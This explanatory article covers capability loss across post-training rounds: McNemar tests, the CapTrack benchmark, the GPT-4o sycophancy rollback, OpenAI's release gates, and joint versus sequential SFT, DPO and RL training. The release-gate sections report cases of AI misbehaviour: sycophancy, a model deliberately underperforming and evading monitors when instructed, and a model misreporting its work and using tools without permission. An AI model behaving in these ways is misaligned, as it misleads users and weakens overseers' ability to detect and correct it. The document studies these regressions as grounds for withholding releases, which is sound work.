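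(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² = 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.0022

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.0043. For the whole suite, with 78 changes each way, the p-value is 1. Lucky guesses add flips in both directions about equally, so they don't bias the test, but they make a real loss harder to detect.

The p-value does not tell the developer how large the loss is. For that it needs error bars. With b items lost, c items gained and n items in total, the standard error of the change is

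SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For verse, the standard error is √(22 − 1.96)/100, or about 4.5 points, so the 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about 5 to about 23 points. If the developer had kept only the two totals and treated them as unrelated samples, the interval would run from 2 to 26. Pairing the results by item narrows the interval because items that are easy or hard for both checkpoints no longer add noise.

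Testing many capabilities also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, even if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The loss in verse is still significant at the threshold for ten capabilities, 0.005, but would go unflagged at the threshold for 50, 0.001.

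A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged capabilities. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with a threshold of 0.05 · i/m, where m is the number of tests. It then flags every capability up to the last rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If four of the 50 capabilities have smaller p-values than verse, verse ranks fifth. Its threshold is then 0.05 · 5/50 = 0.005, so the procedure flags it.

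Detecting a smaller loss requires a test with more items. If 10 of 100 items go from right to wrong and 5 go from wrong to right, the p-value is 0.30. With the same proportions in 1,000 items, the p-value is below 0.0001.

A model may have lost some of a skill even when the measured change isn't statistically significant. Suppose that after a round of training, a model fails 11 of 100 test items it used to pass and passes 11 it used to fail. The measured change is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 9 points both ways, so a loss of 9 points remains possible. To rule out regressions, a developer should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept for each capability, then require the whole interval to stay within that limit.

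### CapTrack's capabilities and severity bands

The developer also has to choose which capabilities to test. CapTrack, a broad testing scheme published by Thede and colleagues in March 2026, defines forgetting as any systematic change that harms what a model can do, how it behaves by default or how reliably it carries out instructions. It has a group of tests for each of these three areas.

The first group, "can", covers what a model achieves with ideal prompting. It includes knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning, use of information in the prompt, faithfulness to evidence, and robustness to changes in wording, topic or language. The "will" group covers default behavior, such as whether a model answers at all, how much relevant information it gives, and how long and heavily formatted its answers are. The "how" group covers execution, which includes obeying constraints, producing valid output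 formats, calling tools, staying consistent over several turns, handling long documents and citing sources.

CapTrack adapts 28 existing benchmarks into about 19,300 test prompts and uses 52 metrics. Some questions appear in several forms. For example, a GSM8K problem may be given as originally written, reworded, or with an instruction to answer in a strict data format. A model that solves the original but fails the strict-format version can still do the arithmetic but no longer formats its answer correctly.

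Fourteen of the 52 metrics use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. It makes narrow decisions, such as whether a text supports one claim, and a fixed rule combines them into a score. When Thede and colleagues recomputed the changes with other judges, the results had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

CapTrack expresses each change as a percentage of the starting model's score and sorts the changes into five bands:

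| Band | Change relative to the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | Loss under 1% |
| Minor | Loss of 1% to 5% |
| Moderate | Loss of 5% to 10% |
| Major | Loss of 10% to 20% |
| Catastrophic | Loss over 20% |

The relative loss therefore depends heavily on the starting score. A drop from 80 to 75 percent is a relative loss of 6.25 percent, which is moderate, while a drop from 20 to 15 percent is a relative loss of 25 percent, which is catastrophic. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that this makes models with high starting scores look more stable.

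### What CapTrack found after SFT and DPO

The experiments used seven models already trained as assistants: Qwen 3 models with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. Each went through one pass of SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, on legal or medical data. An outside company adapting someone else's model would be in the same situation, though the data mix here was fairly careful, since half of the 60,000 SFT examples and 60 percent of the 126,000 preference pairs were general data.

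After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and 0.7 percent higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4 percent. Anyone who tested only knowledge and instruction following in English would have concluded that the model had improved slightly.

SFT caused the largest losses. The table shows selected results for the two Llama models, averaged, after SFT on the legal data.

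| Group | Capability | Change | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | Minor |
| Can | Reasoning | −8.2% | Moderate |
| Can | Robustness across topics | −6.3% | Moderate |
| Can | Robustness across languages | −29.4% | Catastrophic |
| Will | Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | Major |
| Will | Length of answers | −35.8% | Catastrophic |
| Will | Use of formatting | −41.3% | Catastrophic |
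| How | Following instructions | −13.5% | Major |
| How | Valid output formats | −9.2% | Moderate |
| How | Calling tools | −7.2% | Moderate |
| How | Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | Major |

Knowledge declined least of the capabilities in the table, although studies of forgetting test it most often. Long-document handling, which the table leaves out, stayed largely stable. The other model families had different weak points. Gemma lost 11.3 percent in knowledge and skills but only 2.9 percent in instruction following, while Qwen was fairly stable apart from its losses in other languages.

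Applying DPO after SFT undid much of the damage. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent, and its coverage went from 14.1 percent below the original model to 4.8 percent above it. DPO alone also did much less harm than SFT. The average loss was 2.71 percent with DPO and 12.66 percent with SFT when both used the same amount and mix of data, learning rate and batch size. DPO still reduced robustness across languages by about 9 percent in some models. In a smaller trial, GRPO caused an average loss of about 4 percent, but Llama's instruction following and output formats suffered more.

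Some of these changes may not be losses. To test how models handle incomplete requests, Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens, including the question, from long prompts. After SFT, Gemma models attempted an answer 54.9 percent less often. A user might well prefer a model that declines to answer a question it never received. Preferences for shorter answers may also vary between users, such as lawyers and students. The recoveries are ambiguous too, because a model can raise its coverage score by padding its answers. Thede and colleagues leave that possibility to later work.

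Testing a few capabilities is also not enough to tell how the rest have changed. Thede and colleagues calculated the correlation between changes in each pair of capabilities. The median absolute correlation was only 0.21, and 67 percent of pairs had a correlation below 0.3. Remedies also had uneven effects. When general data from Tülu 3 replaced the legal mixture, models lost less coverage but became worse at refusing unsafe requests, and neither mixture was better overall.

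The study's significance test compares each model's average change with its changes in particular groups. The two differ systematically (p < 0.01), which confirms that averages hide a pattern across many models. Unlike McNemar's test, this comparison doesn't establish whether any one model's loss is larger than chance. Thede and colleagues ran every evaluation three times, but at temperature zero, so agreement between the runs gives little indication of how the results would change with different test items.

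This matters most for small benchmarks. One mathematics test in the suite has 100 problems. If a model solved 40 before training and loses three of them without gaining any, its relative loss is 7.5 percent, which CapTrack calls moderate. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25, so the loss may be due to chance. Averaging several benchmarks, as CapTrack does for most capabilities, makes such chance results less likely, but a developer should still compare results before and after training item by item before deciding that a skill has declined.

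### Behavior that changes between released versions

Users of hosted models have a harder time tracking regressions, because the provider may replace a model without saying what changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

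An earlier version of the study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, and the model's accuracy seemed to fall from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model can get nearly everything right or wrong on such a test by always giving the same answer, so a switch in its default from "prime" to "composite" would look like a lost skill. They made a similar point about the coding test. The newer GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and because the study ran the output without removing them, even correct code failed. In their view, the study showed a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability.

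The revised figures support part of this objection. If half the numbers are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent, so the June score of 51 percent is about what a fixed answer would produce. A fixed answer would not produce the March score of 84 percent, so the older version was doing something useful that the newer one had stopped doing. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less willing to reason step by step when the prompt asked it to. In CapTrack's terms, that would be a change in how the model carries out instructions. The model may still be able to do the arithmetic, but a user who sends the same prompt as in March gets worse answers either way.

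Two snapshots also can't show when a change happened, or whether the scores fluctuate constantly. *ChatLog* (2023) addressed this by asking ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily, and fitting a curve to the scores.

People who build software on a model may care less about its average score than about whether particular requests that used to work still do. Researchers call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study from Apple, measured negative flips when one language model replaces another and found rates that reached more than 60 percent. Flips were especially common in summarization. Summaries are scored on a continuous scale, and a slightly lower word overlap with the reference summary can count as a flip, so these rates overstate how many summaries became noticeably worse.

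Updates with smaller overall gains produced more negative flips. This is partly arithmetic. Suppose an update changes the result on 20 of 100 items. If the score rises by 10 points, 15 items went from wrong to right and 5 went from right to wrong. If the score doesn't move, 10 went each way. An update that barely raises the average can therefore be the most disruptive for people who depend on the old model's answers.

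To reduce the flips, the researchers trained a small add-on for the new model, called a compatibility adapter. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut the rate of negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 percent of items. This rate measures what users lose, whatever the cause, and the flips aren't necessarily the result of a later round of training undoing an earlier one, because Meta pretrained Llama 2 separately.

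### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a regression between rounds. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

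OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, each with new post-training. Its researchers typically test many small changes separately and then combine them into an update. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

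Llama 2 got worse at rhyming under a reward that most likely did not account for rhyme. The pressure on GPT-4o was stronger because the new reward could favor the unwanted behavior. The problem came from a combination of changes, so testing each change on its own could not have revealed it.

The finished update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. A small share of users then received it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

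The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well on a test that measures whether raters are pleased. Better statistics would not have helped, because adding more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

Problems became clear within two days of the full release. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI mitigated much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old checkpoint, but the rollback also removed the update's intended improvements.

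### Regressions as grounds for holding back a release

A release gate is a test or review that a model must pass before its developer releases it. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had safety gates, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B test results looked good.

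Two decisions in September 2026 show how OpenAI has since handled known regressions. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with large gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports that scores rose from 83.0 to 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 37.3 to 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model also reports a regression in what the company calls monitorability, meaning how well overseers can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol had and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors on sabotage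 tasks.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It pointed out that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. The drop in monitorability is a regression between versions, but it doesn't prove that later post-training caused forgetting, because OpenAI had also changed the mix of pretraining data.

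The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, did not pass. It was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in *The Wall Street Journal*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also pushed ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed its decision not to release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

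CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carries the Reuters version of the story, also traces the decision to concerns that researchers raised in internal testing. So OpenAI compared the model with an earlier version, and regressions in two behaviors outweighed gains elsewhere. In April 2025, favorable overall results had outweighed the testers' doubts. The decisions differed partly because OpenAI now had tests for the behaviors in question, and a measured decline is harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling that something is off.

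OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra described a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. Within a month, staying in scope was one of the two areas in which Astra's successor had become worse. The later tests may have been harder or different, but a developer still has to repeat the test on every new version, even after a perfect score.

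Checking a model only before public release is also late, because the developer's own staff use new models first. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before internal use began, and the evaluation could block that use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise places alignment testing at internal deployment.

### Losses that no test covers

OpenAI built its scope test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it planned its sycophancy tests after the rollback. Developers often build regression suites this way, adding a test after each failure that would have caught it. OpenAI also tests each new model on jailbreaks, which are prompts that got around the safety training of earlier models. These tests are good at catching repeated failures, but they miss the first occurrence of a new kind of loss.

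Even a broad suite has gaps that are easy to overlook. CapTrack includes open-ended prompts from two collections of conversations, but it scores the first answers only for qualities such as length, hedging, directness and formatting. If a round of training made one of CapTrack's seven models stop rhyming, as happened with Llama 2-Chat, the model could still write poems of the usual length and layout without changing any of the 52 metrics.

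Developers can make the gaps smaller by keeping old tests, even those that are too easy to rank new models. A benchmark on which every new model scores 98 percent is still excellent for detecting losses, because nearly every item can go from right to wrong. Very hard benchmarks are much worse for this purpose. If the old checkpoint solved only 5 percent of the problems, the new one's score can fall by at most 5 points, however badly the skill has suffered.

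Watching models do realistic work can reveal problems that no test item covers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. These methods cover more situations, but someone must still recognize from the output that a skill has been lost. OpenAI's Codex simulation looked for misaligned behavior, so it would not have flagged a rise in clumsy explanations.

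Losses of rare skills are still hard to detect. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for rhymed verse, and a developer replays 54,000 ordinary requests on the old and new checkpoints. The sample will contain about five requests for poems. If all five poems rhymed before and none does now, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even before correcting for tests of other skills. A person who read the five poems would notice the loss at once, as Meta's researchers did with Llama 2, but only if someone had picked those five out of the 54,000.

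## Supervised and preference training: one after the other or together

Most pipelines run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and preference training afterwards, so the model stops learning from the SFT examples partway through. Joint training uses both kinds of data until the end, which may prevent some skill losses that tests can catch only after they happen.

### Two losses and a shared weight

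SFT data pairs a prompt x with an example response y. The SFT loss is the average of

−ln π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. DPO data has a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ for each prompt. DPO computes a margin

m = ln( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − ln( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) )

where π₀ is the frozen copy of the model from before the DPO stage. The DPO loss is the average of

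ln(1 + e^(−βm))

and the constant β sets how quickly it levels off as the margin grows.

A made-up model with three weights, u, v and w, shows how one stage can undo the other. It is trained on one SFT prompt and one preference prompt, each with two possible answers. The log-odds of the SFT example answer are u + v, and those of the preferred answer are w − u. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 percent, and log-odds of 2.5 mean 92.4 percent. Raising u helps on the SFT prompt and hurts on the preference prompt, while v affects only the SFT prompt and w only the preference prompt. All three weights start at 0, and β is 1.

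SFT raises u and v equally, because both help. Suppose it stops when each reaches 2.5. DPO then lowers u and raises w equally, so after the same number of small steps, u is back at 0 and w is at 2.5. Joint training with the same number of updates on each loss also leaves u at 0, because the two losses push it equally in opposite directions, but it raises v and w to about 4.3 each.

| | u | v | w | SFT example answer | Preferred answer |
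|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| After SFT | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 99.3% | 7.6% |
| After SFT, then DPO | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| After joint training | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Training in sequence gives worse results on both prompts than training on them together, because half the change in each stage went into the shared weight u, which SFT raised and DPO lowered back to its starting value. More DPO would make the preferred answer more likely, but it would also keep lowering u, which would make the SFT answer less likely. If the prompts shared no weight, DPO would not affect the probability of the SFT answer.

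### What a KL penalty holds in place

DPO's frozen copy does not prevent this damage. In the example, the DPO loss depends only on w − u, which carries no information about the SFT prompt. Even on preference prompts, the copy constrains the model only loosely. If training halves the probability of both responses in a pair, the margin stays the same, and the lost probability can go to any other response.

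In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the KL penalty toward the SFT model has a similar gap, because training computes it only on the current prompts. The penalty helps preserve the SFT model's format and tone on those prompts, but it can't restore skills that the SFT stage had already damaged.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty would restore InstructGPT's scores on public tests, which had fallen below GPT-3's. Strengthening it reduced the reward significantly, and scores on two reading comprehension tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, never fully recovered. Measuring KL from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

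Mixing in pretraining text worked better. The training maximized the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) + γ · ln π(pretraining text)

where r is the reward, β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. It used eight pretraining examples for every response scored by the reward model. For each small batch, the researchers computed the two gradients one after the other and added them together.

At one setting of γ, the mix reversed the drops in score on both reading tests and lowered reward only slightly. In the broader comparison, it reduced the drops on every public test, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But the model still scored lower than GPT-3 on the two reading tests and in translation. Labelers' preferences hardly changed, although the largest models did slightly worse with the mix.

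This was joint training, but the added loss protected abilities learned in pretraining. To protect a skill taught in SFT, such as writing rhymed verse, that loss would need to include SFT examples of the skill.

### A single loss on a single dataset

ORPO, a method from 2024, adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so that no separate preference stage is needed. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives its loss as the average of

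−ln p(y₊) − λ · ln σ( ln odds(y₊) − ln odds(y₋) )

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to a response's tokens, the odds are p/(1 − p), σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and λ is the weight of the preference term. The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred response. ORPO doesn't require a frozen copy of the model.

According to *ORPO* (2024), comparing probabilities instead of odds would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that is still learning the task. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.5, the rejected response's probability has to fall to 0.091 to make the preferred response's odds ten times higher, but to 0.05 to make its probability ten times higher.

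Both terms of ORPO's loss use the same preference pairs, so ORPO can't preserve a skill that appears only in separate SFT data. For example, Llama 2's annotators wrote rhymed poems for SFT, and ORPO couldn't use those poems unless someone also supplied a worse response to each prompt.

### Alternating between two datasets

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two methods that train on both supervised and preference data throughout, but keep the datasets separate and update on only one loss at a time. The more obvious approach, minimizing the weighted sum λ · (DPO loss) + (1 − λ) · (SFT loss), requires every update to process both kinds of data and hold both calculations in memory.

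At each iteration, ALRIGHT draws preference pairs and takes a DPO step with probability λ. Otherwise, it draws SFT examples and takes an SFT step. On average, the updates follow the gradient of the weighted sum of the two losses.

MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further from its best value. The developer first trains on each loss alone to estimate how low it can go. During joint training, the method subtracts this minimum from the current loss, multiplies the gap by λ for DPO or 1 − λ for SFT, and updates on the loss with the larger result. Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.5 with a minimum of 0.3, and the SFT loss is 1.3 with a minimum of 1.2. The weighted gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the next step uses DPO. In the experiments, MAXRIGHT compared both losses only every tenth step to save memory, and used the last known values in between.

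Fernando and colleagues trained Pythia-1B and Llama 3 8B using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The SFT data were 24,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4. The DPO data were 8,000 preference pairs for Pythia and 6,000 for Llama. The table shows the Llama results, with MMLU accuracy first and win rate second. The win rate is how often GPT-4-Turbo chose the model's response over the preferred response in the dataset. The sequential models went through SFT before DPO.

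| Method | Mostly SFT (λ = 0.25) | Even (λ = 0.5) | Mostly DPO (λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 73.18 / 57.19 | 72.80 / 65.62 | 72.68 / 59.38 |
| Weighted sum | 73.45 / 81.88 | 73.40 / 84.22 | 72.29 / 88.42 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.66 / 88.28 | 72.65 / 85.78 | 75.50 / 87.34 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.35 / 86.56 | 73.42 / 86.09 | 74.24 / 83.75 |

The MMLU results are weak evidence for joint training. Each of the paper's two methods scores below the sequential model in one column, although the paper describes both as consistently better on this test. ALRIGHT's score also drops by 2 points and then rises by nearly 3 as λ increases, so differences between runs may be as large as the effect of joint training. Harmon and colleagues classify the forgetting in this study as low, at about 2 percent on MMLU.

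The win rates of ALRIGHT and the sequential models differ far more, by 20 to 31 points. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model gave a few fragments, including "And stuff," while the ALRIGHT model wrote a paragraph listing hooks, sinkers, bobbers and other gear. Such responses suggest that the gap arises because DPO weakened the fuller style that SFT had taught, which would be a real case of forgetting. But GPT-4-Turbo may favor responses that resemble GPT-4's own, which would exaggerate the gap in quality.

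The sequential baseline was also at a disadvantage. Joint runs stopped once they reached a reference level on the two losses, while sequential runs had no stopping rule. All runs used the same learning rate. Joshi and colleagues found that gentler settings in a later stage can preserve much of what an earlier stage taught, so a better-tuned DPO stage might have narrowed the gap.

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little or no training time compared with sequential training, whereas the weighted sum took up to 58 percent longer. MAXRIGHT also needs the preliminary run on each loss, which these figures don't include.

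### What the proof assumes

Fernando and colleagues also prove that sequential training can leave a gap between the weighted sum of the losses and its minimum, however long the stages run. The theorem says only that there are datasets for which this happens, and the proof constructs one. It has a single weight θ, one preference pair and one SFT example, and the losses simplify to

SFT loss = ln(1 + e^(−θ/2))

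DPO loss = ln(1 + e^(5 + θ/2))

SFT always pushes θ up, while DPO always pushes it down. The average of the two losses is lowest at θ = −5, where each loss is about 2.58. If each stage runs for enough steps, DPO followed by SFT ends at θ = 0 or above, where the average is at least 2.85.

Yet at the joint minimum the model gives the SFT answer only 7.6 percent of the time. In this example, the probabilities of the SFT answer and the preferred answer always add up to 100 percent, so no value of θ does well on both prompts. The proof shows that sequential training can reach a worse compromise between incompatible goals than joint training. It doesn't establish that sequential training loses skills that a single model could have kept at the same time, although the example with three weights shows that this is possible.

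The proof also puts DPO before SFT, the reverse of the usual order. This order fits fine-tuning a finished assistant on new examples better than it fits a laboratory's own pipeline. Both stages run for the same number of steps without a stopping rule, so SFT continues to update θ after it has passed the best compromise between the two objectives.

The analysis also assumes that the log-odds of the answers are linear in the weights. This makes both losses convex, so training cannot get stuck in poor local minima. The assumption would hold if only the model's last layer were trained, but it does not hold for the LoRA training in the experiments. The guarantee that ALRIGHT's expected gap after T updates shrinks at least as fast as ln T / √T relies on the same assumption.

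### Supervised loss alongside reinforcement learning

Similar methods for reasoning models apply SFT together with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Developers still usually apply one after the other, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), argues for combining them because a separate SFT stage can bias the model so strongly that it ends up performing worse. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) adds that training in sequence may disrupt behavior the model has already learned.

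Adding the two losses has given conflicting results. In a preliminary experiment, *SRFT* (2025) found the sum more efficient than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But on math problems for grades 3 to 5, *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) found that a sum with a fixed weight did worse than both the two-stage sequence and reinforcement learning alone.

More elaborate methods control when the model imitates an expert solution:

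- LUFFY puts expert solutions among the model's own attempts in GRPO.
- ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT on problems the model could not solve.
- SRFT adds the losses with weights that depend on how uncertain the model is.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution to continue.
- HPT uses SFT when every attempt at a problem fails, and GRPO otherwise.

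Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many such methods had looked good because of faulty baselines. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, affected runs that split each batch into parts and kept the optimizer on the CPU. Only the gradient from the first part reached the optimizer. A second bug, in the package OpenRLHF and others, gave each part equal weight regardless of how many response tokens it contained. Fixing both raised the average SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3 to 54.0 on six tests. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the DeepSpeed bug had weakened only the baselines. (Fernando and colleagues also built on OpenRLHF, but they used it for both sides of their comparison.)

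The table compares average scores with the corrected baselines. All the methods used the same 46,000 math problems. The scores for LUFFY and ReLIFT come from single reruns by Limozin and colleagues, and those for the other three mixed methods come from the original papers.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, science and general knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
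| SFT, then GRPO | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

The sequence scored clearly highest in mathematics, while SRFT did best on the other subjects. Extra computation doesn't explain the sequence's lead. With only 50 steps of GRPO instead of 500, it still scored 55.6 in mathematics, using about half as much computation as LUFFY and two fifths as much as ReLIFT.

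However, this comparison is a poor test of forgetting. SFT and GRPO used the same problems, so GRPO rewarded the skill that SFT had taught. Qwen's scores rose on all nine tests during GRPO. A reward for correct math answers would not protect an SFT model's ability to rhyme.

### The advantages of a separate SFT stage

Reinforcement learning works best when the model already succeeds some of the time. After SFT, Llama began GRPO with a training reward of about 60 percent. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, its reward started near zero and never exceeded 30 percent in 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues argue that these methods have to teach mathematical skills and refine them at the same time, with hardly any reward to learn from at first. SFT followed by GRPO had a much smaller advantage with Qwen, which had seen far more mathematics in pretraining.

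Separate stages are also easier to tune. Limozin and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for their standard GRPO run. SRFT used a tenth of that SFT rate, and larger batches, for its SFT baseline. That baseline scored 48.3 when Limozin and colleagues reproduced it, compared with 53.8 at the higher rate. A joint method that uses one learning rate for both losses has to compromise between the rates that suit each, and it also needs a weight for each loss.

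Each stage can also use its own data. Lambert describes SFT as teaching format and basic instruction following, and preference training as handling style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A developer who collects new preference data can restart from the saved SFT checkpoint without repeating SFT. In pipelines like InstructGPT's, annotators compare responses from the current model, so they need a competent model before they can begin. Fernando and colleagues avoided this constraint by using existing preference pairs.

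But *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compared SFT runs of different lengths and found that, after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore the ability the model had lost on problems unlike its training data.

### When joint training wins

Joint training helps most clearly when the later data omit something the developer still wants. For InstructGPT, pretraining text protected abilities that the reward and the KL penalty did not. For Llama 3 8B, continued SFT updates preserved a style of response that DPO would otherwise have weakened.

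Training in sequence may do no harm when the objectives are compatible. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) applied DPO for one objective after another in four settings. Earlier preferences partly deteriorated in some cases and stayed stable or improved in others, depending on how the objectives were related, the order in which they were trained and the strength of the training signal. Averages sometimes hid opposite changes in different preference pairs. A later stage can even help. Thede and colleagues found that DPO partly recovered capabilities lost during SFT.

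A developer can also combine the two approaches by running SFT first, collecting preference pairs from the resulting model, and continuing some SFT updates during preference training. InstructGPT did this with pretraining text instead of SFT examples. For reasoning models, Limozin and colleagues leave open whether a mixed stage would help after proper SFT. The papers introducing the mixed methods they examined did not report trying this, because they presented those methods as replacements for the two-stage pipeline.

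## The order of reinforcement learning stages

Many pipelines apply reinforcement learning to several domains, such as conversation, mathematics and code, either one at a time or with all of them mixed in every batch. Training on one domain at a time has caused very little forgetting in some cases, although one would expect it to cause more than mixing does, because each skill is no longer rewarded after its stage ends.

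### The case for one domain at a time

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that went through five stages of reinforcement learning after SFT. The first stage was RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, followed by instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. Every stage used GRPO on the model's latest responses, without a KL penalty.

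One reason to train on math and code in separate stages was that, in a mixed batch, the math answers would have to wait for the code to be checked. A program can check a math answer almost instantly, but checking one batch of code took 416 seconds even after the team had sped it up. Separate stages also let the team choose a response length, temperature and learning rate for each domain.

Wang and colleagues give four reasons to expect little forgetting. The model trains on its own responses, so an old habit keeps appearing in the training data as long as it earns reward. The reward also doesn't require exact wording, so an update doesn't have to replace knowledge that still helps. Different domains largely reward the same things, such as less rambling and fewer errors. Finally, the team kept the prompts of different stages separate, removing mathematics and competitive programming from the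 RLHF prompts because the reward model scores them less reliably than a program does. In an early experiment that left the math prompts in, the AIME 2025 math score dropped by 2 percent.

The first two reasons apply only to behavior that the current prompts elicit, so a coding stage may preserve careful reasoning but not the ability to write rhymed verse.

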